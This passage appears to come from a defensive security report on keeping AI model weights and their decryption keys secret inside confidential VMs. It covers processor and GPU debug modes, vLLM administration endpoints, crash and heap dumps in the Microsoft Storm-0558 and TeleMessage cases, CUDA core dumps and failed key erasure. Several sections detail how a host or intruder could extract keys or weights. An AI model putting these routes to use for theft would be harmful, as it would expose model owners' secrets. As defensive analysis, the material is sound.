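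An attacker could also change the software without editing the configuration. The configuration could refer to a container image by a movable tag such as `latest`, and the measurement covered only the tag. Someone with write access to the image registry could have substituted an inference server that prints its key, and attestation would still have passed. Phala agreed to tell users that production deployments must identify images by hash.

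### Debug modes in the processor

Developers can't normally attach a debugger to a TEE from outside, so processor makers provide a debug mode that removes some or all of the TEE's protection against the host. A TEE in this mode should never receive a production key.

In TDX, the host can set a debug attribute when it creates a VM. With the attribute set, the host can access the VM's private memory and processor state, according to the IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024). It could search the memory for a weight key or copy the weights directly. Sathyanarayanan (2021), in *x86/tdx*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, calls such a VM "by nature, untrusted" and notes that anyone who receives its attestation can see the attribute.

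An approved image has the same measurement in debug mode as in normal operation, because the software hasn't changed and the debug attribute is separate from the measurement. A broker that compares only measurements would therefore send the weight key to a VM whose memory the host can read.

AMD's SEV-SNP has the same weakness. The host starts each VM with a guest policy, and if that policy's debug bit is on, the host can use the processor's security firmware to decrypt pages of the guest's memory. Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole VM. If an enclave is created in debug mode, a debugger on the host can read and change its memory.

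AWS took a different approach with Nitro Enclaves, small isolated VMs that a customer splits off from a rented server. The rented server is the untrusted host, and the customer has to trust Amazon's hypervisor. In debug mode the hypervisor exposes the enclave's console output, according to QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*. This reveals a key only if a program prints it. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that an enclave's measurements are all zero if it is started in debug mode or with an attached console.

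| Technology | What the host can read in debug mode | How attestation shows it | Result if the broker compares only measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The VM's memory and processor state | Debug attribute | The broker releases the key |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The VM's memory | Debug bit in the guest policy | The broker releases the key |
| Intel SGX | The enclave's memory | Debug attribute | The broker releases the key |
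| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Console output | Measurements of zero | The broker refuses, unless its policy accepts zeros |

Zeroed measurements are easy to notice, but a developer may enter zeros as the expected value to make a test work. If that policy reaches production, it accepts every debug enclave, whatever software it runs, because all debug enclaves have zeroed measurements. A policy without measurements is just as permissive. An attacker would still need permission to use the key service. Prowler, a cloud security tool, searches AWS's logs for key requests with zeroed measurements and recommends policies that require specific non-zero values.

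### One bit out of eight

Phala's library for verifying TDX and SGX attestations, dcap-qvl, checked for debug mode, but zkSecurity found the TDX check incomplete. Intel reserves a byte of the TDX attributes for debug flags and tells verifiers to reject a VM if any of them is set. The library checked only the lowest of the eight bits.

Nobody could exploit this at the time, because Intel had reserved the other seven bits for future use. zkSecurity still rated the finding medium, and Phala changed the library to require that the whole byte be zero. The stricter check now seems worthwhile, because a March 2026 change to Linux, also titled *x86/tdx*, lists three profiling attributes next to the debug attribute. These very likely use bits that the old check ignored.

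Checking the flags is useful only if the attestation is genuine. In January 2026 Rahul Saxena, a researcher at Bluethroat Labs, reported a more serious flaw in the same library, dcap-qvl. On each machine, an Intel program called the quoting enclave signs the attestations. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) explains that dcap-qvl didn't require a check of this program's identity, so it could accept a signature from an unauthorised program. An attacker who exploited this might have forged an attestation with every debug flag set to zero.

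Phala rated the flaw critical, made the check mandatory and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Phala also began rejecting machines with outdated or revoked security status by default. Previously, dstack's verifier had only displayed the status. zkSecurity had recommended a separate audit of dcap-qvl the year before.

### Developer-tools mode on NVIDIA GPUs

The weights spend most of their time on the GPU, which has a debug mode of its own. NVIDIA describes three settings for the H100:

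- CC-Off is ordinary operation without confidential computing.
- CC-On activates all the protections and disables the performance counters, which count events inside the GPU and could help a side-channel attacker.
- CC-DevTools follows the same steps as CC-On, but with the security protections disabled and the counters enabled.

The third setting lets developers use Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for recording when each piece of GPU work runs and how long it takes. Its recordings don't contain the weights. The bigger danger is that the setting disables protections, so an owner should assume that the host can read anything on the GPU.

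The host chooses the mode and then resets the GPU to apply it. The reset clears the GPU's memory, so the host can't read the weights by switching modes after they load. But it can choose developer-tools mode before the guest starts, which exposes the weights if the guest doesn't check the mode.

A guest might not notice that its GPU is in developer-tools mode. In CC-On mode, the driver refuses all work until the attestation software or the user sets a flag called GPU-Ready. Developer-tools mode sets this flag automatically, which NVIDIA's release notes list as a known issue (NVIDIA, 2025). A guest that relied on the driver to refuse work would therefore load its weights without attestation.

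If the guest does attest a GPU in developer-tools mode, the attestation fails. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists this mode as one possible reason for measurements that don't match the reference values. An unsupported driver or firmware version can cause the same error, so a team in a hurry could mistake the failure for a compatibility problem and turn off the check.

A key broker can test for the mode directly. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the attestation software reports, including whether the measurements match (`measres`) and whether debug facilities are on (`dbgstat`). The troubleshooting guide links developer-tools mode to mismatched measurements, so a broker should require matching measurements as well as checking `dbgstat`.

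Copied instructions can also cause this mistake. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user pointed out that the company's deployment guide showed developer-tools mode in its example. Someone replied, confirming that CC-On was available for full encryption.

The broker also has to connect the GPU's attestation with that of the VM. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft internet standard, requires whoever releases the secrets to verify the processor, the VM's boot process and the attached GPUs. dstack did not do all of this at first. Until early 2026, Phala's website displayed GPU attestation data without verifying NVIDIA's signatures, and the platform did not enforce the link between processor and GPU. Phala has since added verification to the website, but in February 2026 it was still planning to check the GPU's mode when the VM boots.

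### Administration endpoints in vLLM

An inference server such as vLLM accepts administrative commands at web addresses called endpoints, on the same port where it answers users. vLLM's *Security*, in its September 2026 version, lists these endpoints and the settings that enable them:

| Endpoint | What it does | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| `/collective_rpc` | Runs internal functions of the inference engine | No, only in development mode |
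| `/server_info` | Returns the detailed server configuration | No, only in development mode |
| `/start_profile`, `/stop_profile` | Start and stop the PyTorch profiler | No, only with a profiling option |
| `/tokenizer_info` | Returns chat templates and tokenizer settings | No, it has its own option |
| `/update_weights` | Changes the model's weights | Yes, if the server generates text |
| `/pause` | Stops the server from generating text | Yes, if the server generates text |
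| `/version`, `/load` | Return the version and current load | Yes |

None of them requires the server's API key, even if the owner has set one, because vLLM checks the key only for paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`.

The endpoints most likely to expose secrets are therefore off by default. `/collective_rpc` is the most dangerous because it reaches the processes that hold the plaintext weights. vLLM's guide warns against enabling development mode in production. `/server_info` could reveal a weight decryption key if someone passed it to the server as a setting, much as SGLang's status endpoint revealed API keys.

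Profiles are less sensitive. The profiler in PyTorch, the library vLLM uses for its calculations, records which operations ran and how long they took. It can also record the sizes of the arrays involved, but not normally the numbers in them. A thief who already had the weights of a secret model could still use a profile to help work out its architecture.

`/update_weights` is useful in reinforcement learning, where a training program repeatedly sends new weights to the server. It changes the weights but doesn't return them, so someone who misused it could sabotage the model but not steal it.

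vLLM recommends placing a reverse proxy in front of the server, which passes on requests only for approved endpoints. In a confidential VM, the proxy has to run inside the guest. The host controls the network outside and could go around an external proxy to connect to vLLM's port. An optional second interface, gRPC, needs the same protection if the owner turns it on, because it has no authentication or encryption.

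The host may also be able to turn on development mode, because the environment variable `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` controls it. dstack encrypts environment variables sent to the VM, but zkSecurity found that the host could replace them with its own, since the public key that encrypts them is easy to obtain. The configuration lists the permitted names, so the host could enable development mode only if the owner had put that variable on the list, perhaps for testing. Phala documented the problem and said it planned to authenticate the variables. The profiling option is harder for the host to change, because it is part of the server's start command, which the configuration hash covers.

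### Faults that appear only in production

Removing every debugging tool makes some faults very hard to fix, including performance problems caused by confidential computing. When NVIDIA introduced the H100's confidential mode, encryption on the CPU limited transfers to the GPU to about 4 GB per second. At that speed, 70 GB of weights take about 18 seconds to load. A developer who profiles the same server on an unprotected GPU won't see this delay, so NVIDIA offers a mode that keeps the confidential steps but allows profiling.

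The usual solution is a separate debug image, like Red Hat's. The broker releases only a test model's key to that image. dstack's development image can work this way because the measurement includes a hash of the image's file system. A test model with the same architecture and random weights is enough for many performance problems, since speed depends mostly on array sizes.

Separate images don't protect the production key if the broker checks only their measurements. The host could start the production image in the processor's debug mode, which leaves the measurement unchanged on TDX, SEV-SNP and SGX. The policy for the production key must therefore also require that the debug flags are off and the GPU is in full confidential mode. Somebody should also search the finished production image for debugging tools, because a shared package list can bring them back, as it did with QEMU's guest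 agent.

If a fault occurs only with the real weights, the owner can often investigate it by running the debug image on its own hardware, where it trusts the host. If the fault also depends on the customer's machine or data, the owner can instead add a narrow diagnostic command to the production image, similar to those in Meta's diagnostic service, and approve the new measurement after a code review.

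Approving the debug image for the production key for an afternoon would be quicker, but anyone who could log in during that time could copy the key.

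## Memory written out in crash dumps and heap dumps: Microsoft and TeleMessage

Developers who can't log in to a production machine often ask for a dump of a program's memory instead. A core dump from a crash or a heap dump made on request can contain whatever the program held in plaintext at that moment, and the file then goes wherever the developers work.

The two best-known cases involve a key for signing login tokens and an archive of chat messages, not model weights. In the first case, nobody has shown that a dump was the cause.

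### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, links the group to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

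Storm-0558 got in with forged tokens, the signed messages that prove a user's identity to a mail server. Microsoft's login system signs tokens with private keys, and the group had a copy of a key from 2016. Tokens signed with that key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but the mail servers didn't check this properly, so the group could also get into the accounts of companies and government agencies.

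Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published that September, explained the theft of the key as follows:

1. In April 2021 a system that signed consumer tokens crashed and left a dump of the crashed process.
2. Such dumps should leave out sensitive data, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) let the signing key through. Microsoft's systems didn't notice.
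3. The dump moved from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which is connected to the internet. Credential scanning missed the key there too.
4. Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft itself. It called this route the most probable one.

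### No dump with the key in it

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction. It had not found any crash dump that contained the key.

| Step | Account of September 2023 | What Microsoft and the board said by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The signing system crashes | April 2021 | Not corrected |
| The key gets into the dump | A race condition let it in | No such dump found; the race condition affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment |
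| The dump moves to the corporate network | It did, as part of standard debugging | No rule prohibited this at the time, so it could have happened |
| Scanning misses the key | It did | Microsoft has found limitations in its scanning technology |
| Storm-0558 takes over an engineer's account | After April 2021 | Microsoft dates this intrusion to between April and August 2021, but has no direct evidence linking it to the 2023 attack |
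| Storm-0558 takes the key from the dump | Most probable route | Microsoft doesn't know how or when the group got the key |

It is well established that the group had the key and used it in 2023. There is also some evidence that the group compromised the engineer's account. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the engineer came from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. The steps between the account compromise and the group's possession of the key are inferred.

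Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. It told the board in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate, but took four more months to correct it. The board reports that Microsoft had come to see the crash dump as no more likely than other explanations. In the correction, Microsoft still gives as its "leading hypothesis" that key material left the signing environment through operational errors and that the group found it in a debugging environment. This seems to conflict with the board's report, but Microsoft doesn't mention a crash dump in that hypothesis, so the key could have left in some other file.

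Microsoft now prohibits staff from taking such dumps out of production. The rule is sensible whatever happened in 2021, because a key that decrypts model weights could easily leak the same way. If an inference server crashes inside a confidential VM and a developer copies the dump to an ordinary workstation, anyone who breaks into the workstation can get the key.

The theft of a weight key would be harder to detect, because a thief can use it without contacting the owner's servers. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, and the State Department noticed unusual entries in a log of mailbox access. Microsoft then invalidated the key, which made any later attempt to use it easy to spot.

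The key's age also contributed. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, a month before the crash, but delayed doing so. Later that year, after an outage, it stopped replacing such keys altogether. The board points out that regular replacement would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. Replacing a key that encrypts model weights protects only files encrypted afterwards, so records of who opened or copied a dump need to be kept for as long as the old weights are worth stealing.

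### TeleMessage's public heap dumps

The evidence in the TeleMessage case is much better because the dumps became available. TeleMessage, an Israeli company, made TM SGNL, a modified version of the messaging app Signal that archives customers' messages. The app attracted attention in spring 2025 when a photograph showed Mike Waltz, then US national security adviser, using it.

TeleMessage advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent the company from reading messages. The journalist Micah Lee showed that this claim was false because the archive server received messages in plaintext.

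The server used Spring Boot, a framework for Java programs, with a monitoring add-on called Actuator. Actuator can produce a heap dump at a web address. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-48927 Detail* (2025) describes the flaw as an exposed heap dump endpoint. Lee's *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* (2025) explains that anyone on the internet who opened the address received a copy of the server's heap, including chat messages.

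A hacker found the address on 4 May 2025. The title of Lee's *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (2025) gives the time needed as 20 minutes. Evotek's *Signal Flaw?*, which retells a report in WIRED, says that the hacker downloaded a 150 MB dump and searched it for the word "password". The search turned up usernames and passwords, including those of a US Customs and Border Protection employee. The hacker also found internal chats from Coinbase, but Coinbase said that no sensitive customer information had leaked. A second person hacked TeleMessage the next day.

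DDoSecrets, a group that archives leaked data, later offered 410 GB of the dumps to journalists and researchers. Some parts contain whole messages, while others contain only senders, recipients, times and group names, according to DDoSecrets's description in Cyber Daily. Lee's *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more* (2025) gives an idea of who was affected.

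All the dumps date from 4 May. If each was about 150 MB, there were roughly 2,700 of them, which fits the group's phrase "thousands of heap dumps". One dump shows only what the server held at one moment, so a message that passes through memory in a few seconds would probably be missing from a single dump but appear somewhere in thousands. The same applies to a weight key that a program holds only briefly after startup.

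On 1 July, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-48927* (2025) gives 22 July as the deadline for action. Affected agencies had to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the product. Closing the endpoint did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

Large models usually run on Python and C++ software, so this endpoint is unlikely to expose plaintext weights. But the services around a model may well use Java. A key broker with the same mistake would expose any weight key in its memory, and an attacker could steal the key without accessing the confidential VM. Like vLLM's administration endpoints, a heap dump endpoint has to be unreachable from outside or require a login.

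### How Linux makes a core dump

When a process on Linux crashes, the kernel can write a core dump automatically. Whether the dump exposes model weights depends on three details.

The first is which memory the kernel includes. By default it writes out memory that the program has allocated or changed, such as its heap and thread stacks. It leaves out unchanged data mapped from a file, since that data is already on disk.

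Suppose an inference server decrypts a 140 GB model into ordinary memory and then crashes. A complete crash dump would contain the whole model. If the server had instead written the decrypted model to a file and mapped it, a default dump would leave out the weights, but the plaintext file would be on disk. Either dump would contain the weight key if the key was still in memory.

A kernel setting called `core_pattern` determines where the dump goes. It can specify either a file name for the dump or a program, known as a crash handler, that the kernel starts and sends the dump to through a pipe. Ubuntu uses a handler called Apport, while Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and Fedora use systemd-coredump. Each handler stores its dumps in a fixed directory.

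All the containers on a machine share one kernel and therefore one `core_pattern` setting. If that setting names a handler, the kernel normally starts the handler outside the container that crashed. The handler then saves the dump in the machine's own crash directory, even if the container keeps all its data on an encrypted volume. The machine's administrator can read the dump there, and backup software may copy it. Apport can also forward a dump to a handler inside the container.

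In a confidential pod, the guest has its own kernel, so a dump written outside the container is still inside the guest. The host can't read the dump while it stays there, but it can if the crash directory is on an unencrypted disk that the host supplies, or if the guest uploads the dump to a server the host controls.

The guest's kernel can also crash. If the kdump tool is enabled, it can then save the VM's entire memory, including every program's keys.

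### When the crash handler lets the wrong user in

A crash handler receives other programs' secrets and must restrict who can read them. Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) describes how both of the common handlers could let unauthorized local users read those secrets.

Some Linux programs run with more privileges than the user who starts them. For example, a program that checks passwords has to read the file of password hashes, which ordinary users can't read. If such a program crashes, its user must not see the dump. The handlers decided whether to give the user access by looking up the crashed process by its number, but Linux reuses process numbers. A local user could replace the crashed process with a harmless one at the right moment, and the handler would then let the user read the privileged program's memory.

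The Apport flaw is CVE-2025-5054 and the systemd-coredump flaw is CVE-2025-4598. Qualys recovered password hashes on Ubuntu 24.04 and on Fedora 40 and 41. Qualys (2025) says that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 also uses systemd-coredump by default.

While working on these flaws, the researchers noticed a simpler problem. The kernel keeps a "dumpable" flag for each process, which indicates whether an ordinary user may see its memory, but systemd-coredump didn't request this flag. An ordinary user could therefore read dumps of services that had started as root and then switched to that user's account. The researchers recovered half of the SSH server's private host key from its memory.

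This second problem is more relevant to model weights. A carefully designed inference server might start as root, fetch the weight key and switch to an account with few privileges before it accepts requests. The switch limits what an intruder can do, but it doesn't remove the key from memory. With the faulty handler, another program under the same account could have crashed the server and read the key from the dump. An attacker who recovered only half of a 32-byte key would still face 2^128 possibilities, far too many to try, but Qualys expected that others could improve the attack.

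The host can't use either flaw directly because it has no account in the guest, but a compromised sidecar or monitoring program might. Ubuntu's developers rate the severity of the flaws at 4.7 out of 10, because an attacker needs local access and the attack is complex (Galland, 2025, *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*).

The fix makes handlers check the flag in every case. Linux can now also give the handler a reliable reference to the crashed process, so that the handler can detect a replacement. Administrators who couldn't update at once could turn off dumps for privileged programs and for services that drop their privileges, but they would then have no dumps from those programs to examine after a crash.

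systemd-coredump had leaked dumps before. Until December 2022 it let users read the dumps of privileged programs they had started, without any race. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *New Linux Vulnerabilities Expose Password Hashes via Core Dumps* quotes, blames engineers for putting old debugging tools into modern production images without redesigning them. An owner who builds a guest image from a standard Linux distribution very likely includes one of these handlers without having chosen it.

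### Minidumps and crash-reporting services

A core dump of a large program is too big to send over the internet after every crash, so many applications send a minidump instead. Microsoft developed this format for Windows, and crash reporters on other systems have adopted it. A typical minidump lists the program's loaded libraries and contains each thread's stack and processor registers, but little or nothing of the heap. It is usually a few megabytes at most.

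That is far too small for the weights of a large model, but a 32-byte key fits easily. A crash during decryption is the most dangerous kind because the key may then be on the stack or in the registers. A function that decrypts weights may keep the key, or a copy of it, in a local variable on the stack. AES also expands its key into a longer series of values before encrypting or decrypting, and the processor's AES instructions use these values from registers. In AES-256, the first 32 bytes of the series are the key itself.

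The crash reporter then uploads the minidump, often to another company's service. The service has to read the minidump to group similar crashes and show them to developers. Anyone with an account on the dashboard may be able to download the file. If the crash happened in a third-party component with its own reporter, the dump may go to that component's maker.

Network monitoring won't help much, because a few megabytes sent to a known crash-reporting service look normal.

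For most faults, developers need to know which functions were running and on which lines. Software inside the guest can work this out from the dump, send only the names and line numbers, and delete the rest. This loses the values of variables, which are sometimes the only clue to a fault. Error messages need the same care because a program may include a value in them.

### GPU memory in CUDA core dumps

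GPUs can also produce core dumps. When a program fails while using CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs, the driver can save the GPU's state in a file. By default, this file includes global memory, the GPU's main memory, which holds the weights.

*CUDA Core Dump* (Kaichao You, 2025) explains how vLLM's developers use these dumps to find invalid memory accesses. On a GPU, the usual error message often appears long after the fault and points to the wrong place, whereas the dump identifies the code that failed. A full dump for a large model would take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the article recommends leaving memory out to save space rather than to keep it secret.

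CUDA core dumps are off unless someone sets an environment variable or enables them in the program. NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB*, the manual for the company's debugger, lists options that limit their contents:

| Option | Effect | Are the weights still in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Saves all the memory the driver can access | Yes |
| `skip_global_memory` | Leaves out the GPU's main memory | Mostly not |
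| `skip_shared_memory`, `skip_local_memory` | Leave out smaller working areas, which can hold fragments of weights | Yes, unless combined with the option above |
| `faulted_contexts_only` | Saves only GPU programs that had an error | Yes, if the inference server is the one that failed |
| `gzip_compress` | Compresses the file | Yes |
| `log_only` | Records the error but writes no dump | No |

NVIDIA's documents describe `skip_global_memory` differently. The manual describes it as leaving out global memory, but the *Coredump Attributes Control API* mentions only global data that doesn't belong to any running program's context. An owner can test what the setting leaves out by loading a model with a known pattern in its weights, forcing an error and searching the dump for the pattern. The driver can also print how many bytes of global memory it is writing, which would make a wrong setting easy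 to notice.

Even with the right options, a crash can expose the weights in main memory. By default, the driver aborts the program on the CPU once the GPU dump is complete, which also triggers an ordinary core dump. The GPU options don't affect that second file. The `skip_abort` option prevents the abort, but Kaichao You warns that it can make the program ignore the error and continue with corrupted data. It is safer to let the program abort and block the ordinary core dump through Linux.

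In CUDA 13.0, NVIDIA removed support for `CUDA_ENABLE_LIGHTWEIGHT_COREDUMP`, an older variable that left GPU memory out of dumps. A team that still relies on it would probably get full dumps after upgrading, even if it hadn't changed its settings.

A program can't reliably protect itself either, because environment variables set before CUDA starts always override the dump settings the program chooses through CUDA's programming interface. Whoever controls the environment can therefore turn dumps on and choose where they go. If a host can supply variables to the guest, as with dstack, the list of permitted names should exclude the CUDA dump variables.

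The dump can go to a file, a pipe or another program. Containers often disappear after a crash, so Kaichao You suggests writing the dump to persistent storage. In a confidential VM that storage needs encryption, because it may belong to the host.

Developers can also request a dump from a program that hasn't crashed. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* explains how to do this for GPU code that never finishes. Once someone has enabled the feature, any process that can write to a particular pipe can trigger a dump. Reading the dump doesn't require a GPU, so a thief could examine it on a laptop with a large enough disk.

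### Do GPU dumps work in confidential computing mode?

According to the current NVIDIA manual, a GPU in confidential computing mode can produce core dumps only in developer-tools mode, in which attestation fails. If the key broker requires a valid GPU attestation, a GPU that holds confidential weights should therefore be unable to dump them.

An older set of NVIDIA release notes for the H100 contradicts this by listing "GPU Crash Dump" among the supported developer tools, although the debugger isn't supported. The term may refer to a different tool, or NVIDIA may have changed the behaviour since. The manual is probably right because it is newer and more specific, but an owner can check by causing a GPU error on a test system in full confidential mode and looking for a dump.

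The restriction covers only the GPU. Linux writes core dumps in a confidential VM as it does anywhere else, and these can contain the weight key and any copy of the weights left in main memory.

### What the controls miss

The safest choice for a production server is to disable dumps, but this takes more than one setting. Administrators commonly set the maximum size of a core dump to zero, which stops the kernel from writing a file. However, the kernel ignores this limit when it sends the dump to a crash handler, so the secret is then safe only if the handler respects the limit. Replacing the handler in the measured image with a program that discards its input is more reliable. Java heap dumps, CUDA dumps and crash reporters each have their own settings. Java can write a heap dump automatically when it runs out of memory.

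Operators also tend to turn disabled dumps back on temporarily, for example when a server crashes every night and nobody can reproduce the fault. As with other debug images, the owner should not approve an image with dumps enabled to receive the production key.

A program can instead mark particular pages for Linux to leave out of a core dump. This suits a weight key, which fits on one page, and lets developers keep the rest of the dump. But it is hard to find every copy of the key. The cryptographic library may hold the expanded key elsewhere, and the buffer that received the broker's reply may still contain the original. To exclude the weights, every piece of software that copies them would have to mark its own copy. Erasing the key before a crash avoids part of this problem, though erasure can fail too. Kernel settings can also exclude whole categories of memory, but the heap and the stacks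 are in the same category, so a dump without the key would usually lack the stacks that developers need.

Encrypting a complete dump protects it without removing data that is useful for debugging. The kernel and the CUDA driver can both send a dump straight to a program, which could encrypt it with a public key while the owner keeps the matching private key offline. Anyone who finds the file on a disk or a crash server then sees only ciphertext. The public key has to be part of the measured image, or the host could substitute its own. The program must also encrypt the data as it arrives, because a temporary plaintext file would expose the same data.

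The protection ends when a developer decrypts the dump. If that happens on an ordinary workstation, the key is again in a debugging environment on a corporate network. The owner can avoid this by having developers decrypt the dump on an isolated machine, or in a second confidential VM from which they can export their findings but not the dump.

Scanning can catch a secret before a dump leaves the protected environment. General scanners would probably miss a random weight key, but the key's owner can scan for that specific key. The scanner can store a hash instead of the key itself and compare it with the hash of every 32-byte stretch of the dump. A 1 GB dump has about a billion such stretches, which an ordinary server can hash in minutes. For the weights, the scanner can search for a few short samples from different parts of the model.

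As with logs, the scan must also cover encoded forms of the key, and even then it would miss half a key. A clean result is therefore a poor reason to move a dump somewhere less secure. In Microsoft's original account, the dump left the production network because people believed it contained no key.

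## Erasing keys from memory, and why the erasure can fail

A crash dump can't reveal a key that the program has already erased. Overwriting a secret once the program no longer needs it is called zeroization, and it usually takes one line of code. But the compiler may delete that line, and the program has often made other copies of the secret that the line doesn't overwrite.

### How a compiler deletes the erasure

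This C function loads a model and then tries to erase the weight key:

```
void load_model(void)
{
    unsigned char key[32];
    fetch_key(key);
    decrypt_weights(key);
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
}
```

The last line fills the 32 bytes with zeros. The function then ends, and under the rules of C nothing can read `key` again. The compiler may therefore remove the line as unnecessary, an optimisation called dead store elimination. If it does, the key stays on the stack, the memory for local variables, until another function overwrites it. Ordinary tests don't catch this because the program produces the same results either way.

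Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, trace complaints about the problem back to 2002. In January 2016 the developers of OpenSSH, a program for remote login, fixed a flaw that let a malicious server read a user's private keys. The attack relied on both a bug that disclosed memory and erasures that had failed.

### Eleven security projects

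Yang and colleagues examined eleven open-source security projects, using the versions current in October 2016. They changed the Clang compiler to report each write it removed because nothing read the memory afterwards. They then checked by hand which of those writes were erasures and whether the data was sensitive.

| Project | Erasures removed | Of sensitive data | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
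| NSS | 15 | 9 | Flawed |
| OpenVPN | 8 | 8 | Flawed |
| Kerberos | 10 | 2 | Flawed |
| Libsodium | 0 | 0 | Flawed |
| Tarsnap | 11 | 10 | Inconsistent |
| Libgcrypt | 2 | 2 | Inconsistent |
| Crypto++ | 1 | 1 | Inconsistent |
| Tor | 4 | 0 | Inconsistent |
| Bitcoin, OpenSSH, OpenSSL | 0 | 0 | Effective |

"Flawed" means the project's erasing function could fail in at least one configuration. Libsodium is rated flawed although it lost no erasures in its normal build. The "inconsistent" projects had a reliable function, but their programmers sometimes used plain `memset` instead.

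The compiler removed erasures at 51 places in the code, 32 of them involving sensitive data. An attacker would still need another flaw to read the memory. Tarsnap, a backup service, is the closest parallel to a model loader. One of its functions decrypted a key into a buffer and then called `memset` to erase the buffer, but the compiler deleted the call. Tarsnap's developers had already fixed the erasures of sensitive data, but had not yet included the fixes in a stable release.

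### Which methods held

The study also compared the tricks that programmers use to keep the compiler from removing an erasure:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows' `SecureZeroMemory` | Effective; Microsoft's compiler never removes it |
| `explicit_bzero` on OpenBSD and FreeBSD | Effective if the program loads the C library at run time |
| Erasing code in assembly language | Effective, but each processor type needs its own version |
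| Writing through a "volatile" pointer, which marks memory that may change unexpectedly | Worked with all three compilers tested, without a guarantee from the C standard |
| A memory barrier, which tells the compiler that other code may read the buffer | Worked if the barrier named the buffer; Clang could ignore one that didn't |
| Putting `memset` in a separate source file | Can fail with link-time optimisation, which lets the compiler analyse the whole program at once |
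| Turning off the compiler's built-in `memset` | Failed in some configurations |

*Erasing Sensitive Data*, in the manual of the GNU C Library (the standard C library on most Linux systems), warns that some compilers remove the erasure even when the program writes through a volatile pointer. Programmers should therefore use a function that the platform guarantees will erase the data, if it has one.

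In 2017, C had no widely available function of this kind. The 2011 standard included `memset_s`, but only in an optional part that the major compilers didn't support. In *memset_explicit*, Ojeda (2021) proposed a replacement that takes the same arguments as `memset`, and C23, the 2023 version of the standard, includes it. The last line of the example above would become `memset_explicit(key, 0, sizeof key)`.

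C libraries have been slow to add `memset_explicit`. The GNU C Library, which already had `explicit_bzero`, added it in January 2026 (Huettel, 2026, *The GNU C Library version 2.43 is now available*). The maintainer of musl, a smaller C library common in containers, had not started merging C23 features by June 2025 (Felker, 2025, *c23 memset_explicit()*). Code that has to run everywhere still needs a fallback for libraries without the function.

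A team can check its own programs by looking for the erasure in the compiled code. Trail of Bits' *zeroize-audit* automates this with an AI coding assistant, searching for secrets that the program never erases and for erasures that the compiler removed.

### Copies outside the buffer

Even a guaranteed erasure clears only the buffer passed to it. A processor calculates in registers, its own small storage areas, and when these run out, the compiler saves, or "spills", their contents to the stack. These copies have no name in the source code, so no library function can find them.

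Erasing a key can even create a copy of it. According to the GNU C Library manual, this can happen when a program keeps the key only in registers. The program has to give the key an address to call `explicit_bzero`, so it copies the key into RAM and erases that copy, leaving the original in the registers. The manual still recommends erasing in most situations.

The password-hashing code in musl erases the data a hash leaves behind by running the hash a second time with a test password, which overwrites the same registers and the same part of the stack. This is slow, but it also checks that the hash works.

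Ordinary programming also creates copies of keys. When a buffer becomes too small, the program may allocate a larger one, copy the contents and release the old one without clearing it. A cryptographic library keeps the expanded AES key in its own data structure, called a context, so erasing the caller's buffer leaves the key in the context. The kernel also keeps copies of data that passes through pipes and network connections, which a program can't overwrite.

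The C standards committee considered adding a note to the new function's definition saying that compilers might also clear such copies. Ojeda records 8 votes for it, 7 against and 6 abstentions, which the committee counted as no clear consensus.

### Following a password through a whole system

In *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation* (2004), Chow, Pfaff and colleagues measured how far a secret spreads. They ran Linux on a simulated computer that attached a marker to every byte of memory. When software copied a marked byte or used it in a calculation, the simulator marked the result as well. This let them find a password even after a program had changed its encoding.

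In one experiment, an Apache web server received a password and passed it to a short Perl script that did nothing with it. After Apache had finished the request, the complete password was still in eight places: a kernel network buffer, three Apache buffers, a kernel pipe buffer, a Perl input buffer and two Perl strings.

Each copy lasted until something else reused its space. One of Apache's copies was on the stack, where the next such request to that process would normally overwrite it. Perl's input buffer lasted at least as long as the script. In the text editor Emacs, one queue kept a typed password until about 4,096 further key presses or mouse actions had replaced it. Linux's random number generator also stored keystrokes in a queue, where they could remain for seconds or minutes on a busy machine and for hours or days on a suspended one.

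Chow and colleagues could give no simple limit on how long data lasts in buffers that a program has released, because memory allocators reuse space in complicated ways. They worked out most of these lifetimes from the code and left long-term measurements to future work.

The researchers halved the amount of password data in the Mozilla browser's memory with a small change that made the browser clear text strings before releasing them.

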